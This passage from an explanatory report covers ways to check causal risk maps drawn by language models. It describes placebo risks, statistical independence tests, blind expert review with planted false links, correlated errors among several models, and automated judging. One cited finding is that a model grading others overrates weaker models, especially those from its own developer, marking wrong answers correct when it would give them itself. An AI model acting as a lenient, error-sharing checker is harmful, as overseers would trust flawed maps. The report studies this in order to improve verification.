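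These questions can reveal a missing link only if the ministry also asks about the 24 pairs without an arrow. The answers also come from a model, so an error about the country's farms may affect all of them.

### A risk that should connect to nothing

A placebo risk is one with no links to the other risks on the list. Adding one shows how many links a model draws where none exist, much as a placebo in a drug trial shows how much patients improve without the drug. The ministry could add "close passes by small asteroids" to its list. An asteroid that misses the Earth doesn't affect the harvest, and government borrowing doesn't affect the asteroid, so the correct answer for all 12 new pairs is no.

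If the model draws three of the 12 links, it accepts about a quarter of obviously false ones, and the rest of its map deserves little trust. Drawing none is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that accepted 22% of such links would still reject all 12 about one time in twenty. Ten placebos would give 120 pairs, and rejecting them all would lower that upper limit from 22% to about 2.5%, provided the answers are independent. The measured rate is also a minimum, because asteroids are easier to dismiss than power cuts, so a good placebo should sound as if it belongs on the map.

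The check measures how readily a model infers causes in general, but it doesn't identify which arrows on a map are false. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) suggests that the check would often find a bias. It gave three models medical cases with no sign of an effect, such as a pill with which 40% of patients recovered, the same share as without it. All three models still systematically inferred causes. The useless hurricane posts were a similar control for maps that a model extracts from texts.

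### Comparing the map with data

A causal map implies that some of its nodes should be statistically independent once others are held fixed. If hydropower has no effect on the harvest, the two should be unrelated among years with the same rainfall. Suppose the ministry has records for 40 years, including some in which the turbines broke down despite good rain:

| | Poor harvests when hydropower was low | Poor harvests when hydropower was normal |
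|---|---|---|
| All 40 years | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| 20 dry years | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 20 wet years | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

Across all years, low hydropower output coincides with poor harvests. The connection disappears within the dry years and within the wet years, as one would expect if drought caused both shortfalls. The ministry can therefore remove the arrow between hydropower and harvests.

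The same reasoning can show that a link is missing. On the model's map, hydropower affects borrowing only through the harvest and food prices, so among years with the same food prices, borrowing should not depend on hydropower. In the real country it does, because of the diesel, so the data contradict the map. The contradiction doesn't show which arrow to add, since something missing from the map might affect both hydropower and borrowing.

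Srivastava and colleagues used such tests to remove extra links from diagrams drawn with a model's help. For each link, their program searched for a small set of other variables that should make the two linked variables independent if the link were false, then tested whether it did.

The method needs data, which are usually scarce for global risks. Two cells of the table contain only five years each, so one more poor harvest in either cell would change its percentage by 20 points. With so few years, the ministry could easily miss a real but modest effect and delete a true link. Feedback loops make the tests harder to interpret, and some risks, such as "erosion of social cohesion", may have no data at all.

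### Blind review with planted links

Experts can catch errors that the other checks miss, especially when they know the country. Somebody else should first remove any sign of who drew the map and mix in links from a human one, so that the experts' opinion of language models doesn't affect their judgement. *InsightFlow* (2026) used three blinded raters to judge causal maps of therapy sessions. The model's maps were about as similar to human maps as two human annotators' maps were to each other. But one group of annotators agreed no more than chance would predict on whether the nodes were plausible, so a single expert's approval can be very weak evidence.

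Discussion between reviewers may help. In *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% afterwards, but part of the rise comes from the second figure counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

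The organiser can measure how careful the reviewers are by planting false links in the map. These should resemble the mistakes that models make, such as reversed arrows and arrows between two effects of the same cause. The reviewers should know that the map contains planted links, but not how many or which ones. The organiser keeps a list of the planted links and deletes them after the review.

Making planted errors hard enough to find takes work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made harder errors, partly by deleting information. In the final test, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may differ from models here, but the result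 is a reason to also delete a few well-established arrows from the map and ask the reviewers what is missing.

### Estimating how many false links remain

Six links are too few for statistics, so take the map of 50 risks from the beginning, which had 331 arrows, of which 98 were right and 233 spurious. The organiser plants 40 false links. The reviewers reject 30 of these, a catch rate of 75%, and also reject 175 of the map's own links. If they catch the map's own false links at the same rate, then:

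- The map had about 175 / 0.75 = 233 spurious links.
- About 233 − 175 = 58 of them remain.

If all the rejections were correct, 98 of the 156 links in the reviewed map are right, or about 63%, up from 30% before the review. More than a third of the links are still wrong, even though experts approved every one.

The estimate is rough because catching 30 out of 40 is compatible with a true catch rate of 60% to 86%. Between about 28 and 117 false links could therefore remain.

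Reviewers also reject some true links. In a test that *When Auditors Fabricate* describes, a model reported six errors in a document, none of them planted, and the researchers could not tell whether it had invented them or found real defects. Planting some links that are known to be true helps to correct for this. If reviewers reject a share c of the planted false links and a share w of the planted true ones, and they reject X of the map's own N links, then:

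spurious links = (X − w × N) / (c − w)

With w at 10%, they would reject about 185 of the 331 links instead of 175, and the formula still gives about 233.

The calculation assumes that the planted links are as hard to catch as the model's real mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of the planted links but only half of the model's 233 mistaken links, because the model's explanations for those are more convincing. They would reject about 117, and the organiser would estimate that 39 remain when the true number is about 117. Litvak suggests a similar calculation for errors in scientific papers and warns that it does not work for types of error that no reviewer can catch.

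### Why three votes can be worth less than two

Some people check a map by asking several models and keeping the links they all agree on. Suppose three models each wrongly report a link for 20% of unlinked pairs. If their errors are independent, all three will do so for only 0.2³ = 0.8% of unlinked pairs. If they always make the same errors, they will all do so for 20%, the same as one model alone.

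Real models fall somewhere in between. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues give the chance that both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 20% and a correlation of 0.39, this is 10.2%, compared with 4% for independent errors. For three models the correlation alone doesn't settle the answer. A simple assumption is that all three share one answer 39% of the time and answer independently otherwise. Applied to the 2,450 pairs in the map of 50 risks, of which 122 are real links, the rule "keep a link if all three accept it" gives:

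| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false link gets three votes | 0.8% | 8.3% | 20% |
| False links on the map | 19 | 193 | 466 |
| Real links on the map | 62 | 76 | 98 |
| Precision | 77% | 28% | 17% |

Three independent models would produce quite a good map, though it would miss half of the real links. But with a correlation of 0.39 between the models, nearly three-quarters of the links that all three accept are false.

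The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. It is the average correlation between the errors of two models. A standard formula converts it into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine models count as 2.2 independent votes, and three count as 1.7. Even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

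Other studies also found that language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

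Choosing models from different developers seems to help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share did not fall.

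None of these correlations was measured on cross-domain causal links. The study by Kumar and colleagues comes closest. It found that agreement between models was on average a better guide than the models' stated confidence, though the difference was again not significant. Agreement is therefore some evidence for a link, but much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of votes.

Using several models together is more useful for finding possible links between risks than for confirming them. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Litvak's reviewers together likewise found far more errors than the best reviewer did alone. A ministry looking for missing links could collect every link that any model proposes,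 then check the list by other means.

### Models as judges

Reviewing hundreds of links by hand is tedious. A model can review them instead, but how well this works seems to depend on the question. Models can find specific defects cheaply. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors at about four cents each, though the test didn't measure how many of the other problems the model reported were false alarms.

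The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two older models manuscripts with 145 verified errors. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content, which is still low. Asking a model to check each arrow against its passage should therefore find more errors than asking it to "review this map", which may produce an assessment of how the map reads.

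Models do worse when the judgement has no clear right answer. *TASTE* tests whether models can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most of the models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Choosing a proposal also isn't the same as judging a causal link, but it is similar to deciding whether a link is important enough to belong on a map, and the result gives little reason to leave that decision to a model.

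A language model checking a risk map is also too lenient if it shares the errors of the model that made the map. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model grading others overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

### Do reviewers trust fluent explanations too much?

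Human reviewers have a different weakness. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot whose answers were sometimes wrong. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
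|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why agreement with wrong answers is so high in every row. The differences between the rows matter more. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right, while sources alone helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 never opened a source. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Similarly, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

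These participants were members of the public answering factual questions, so the results may exaggerate the danger for specialists. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Nine found it and four did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own work. Some of the nine also had experts do such tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker than in the rest. A reviewer of a cross-domain map is somewhere between a specialist and a member of the public. For example, an agronomist judging the link from hydropower to the harvest is an expert on harvests but not on hydropower.

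No experiment seems to have tested reviewers on causal maps directly. Until one does, it would be sensible to show reviewers each link with its source, ask for a verdict, and only then reveal the model's explanation. If the model gave conflicting answers in the reworded runs, the reviewers should see that too.

### What each check costs

The figures below are rough estimates for the map of 50 risks, based on ten minutes to trace a passage, two minutes to read a model's answers about a link, and three minutes for an expert to judge a link.

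| Check | Cost | Use on real cross-domain maps |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing links to passages | 55 hours, and far more to read the studies | Yes, on population change and disasters |
| Five wordings for every pair | 12,250 short questions to a model | Repeated runs on power grid outages |
| Reverse, mechanism and shared cause | 1,000 questions and 11 hours of reading | Apparently not; tried on health data |
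| Ten placebo risks | 1,000 questions | Apparently not |
| Testing independences | Days or weeks, if data exist | Apparently not; tried on standard test diagrams |
| Three experts, 40 planted links | 56 hours of experts' time | Expert panels yes, planted links apparently not |

Placebo risks are the most useful check for the effort, since they take almost no work and can show within an hour that a model links risks indiscriminately. Rewording also takes little effort, but it mostly removes unstable errors, and the stable ones may do more harm because they look well supported. Planted links add little work to a review that has to happen anyway, and they are the only check here that estimates how many false links the reviewers missed.

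Tracing every link back to its study takes too much work for most large maps. It makes more sense to save the tracing and the best experts for links on paths that somebody plans to act on. Which experts check the links can matter more than how many do. In the example, an engineer at the state electricity company would know both that the farms have no electric pumps and who pays for the diesel.
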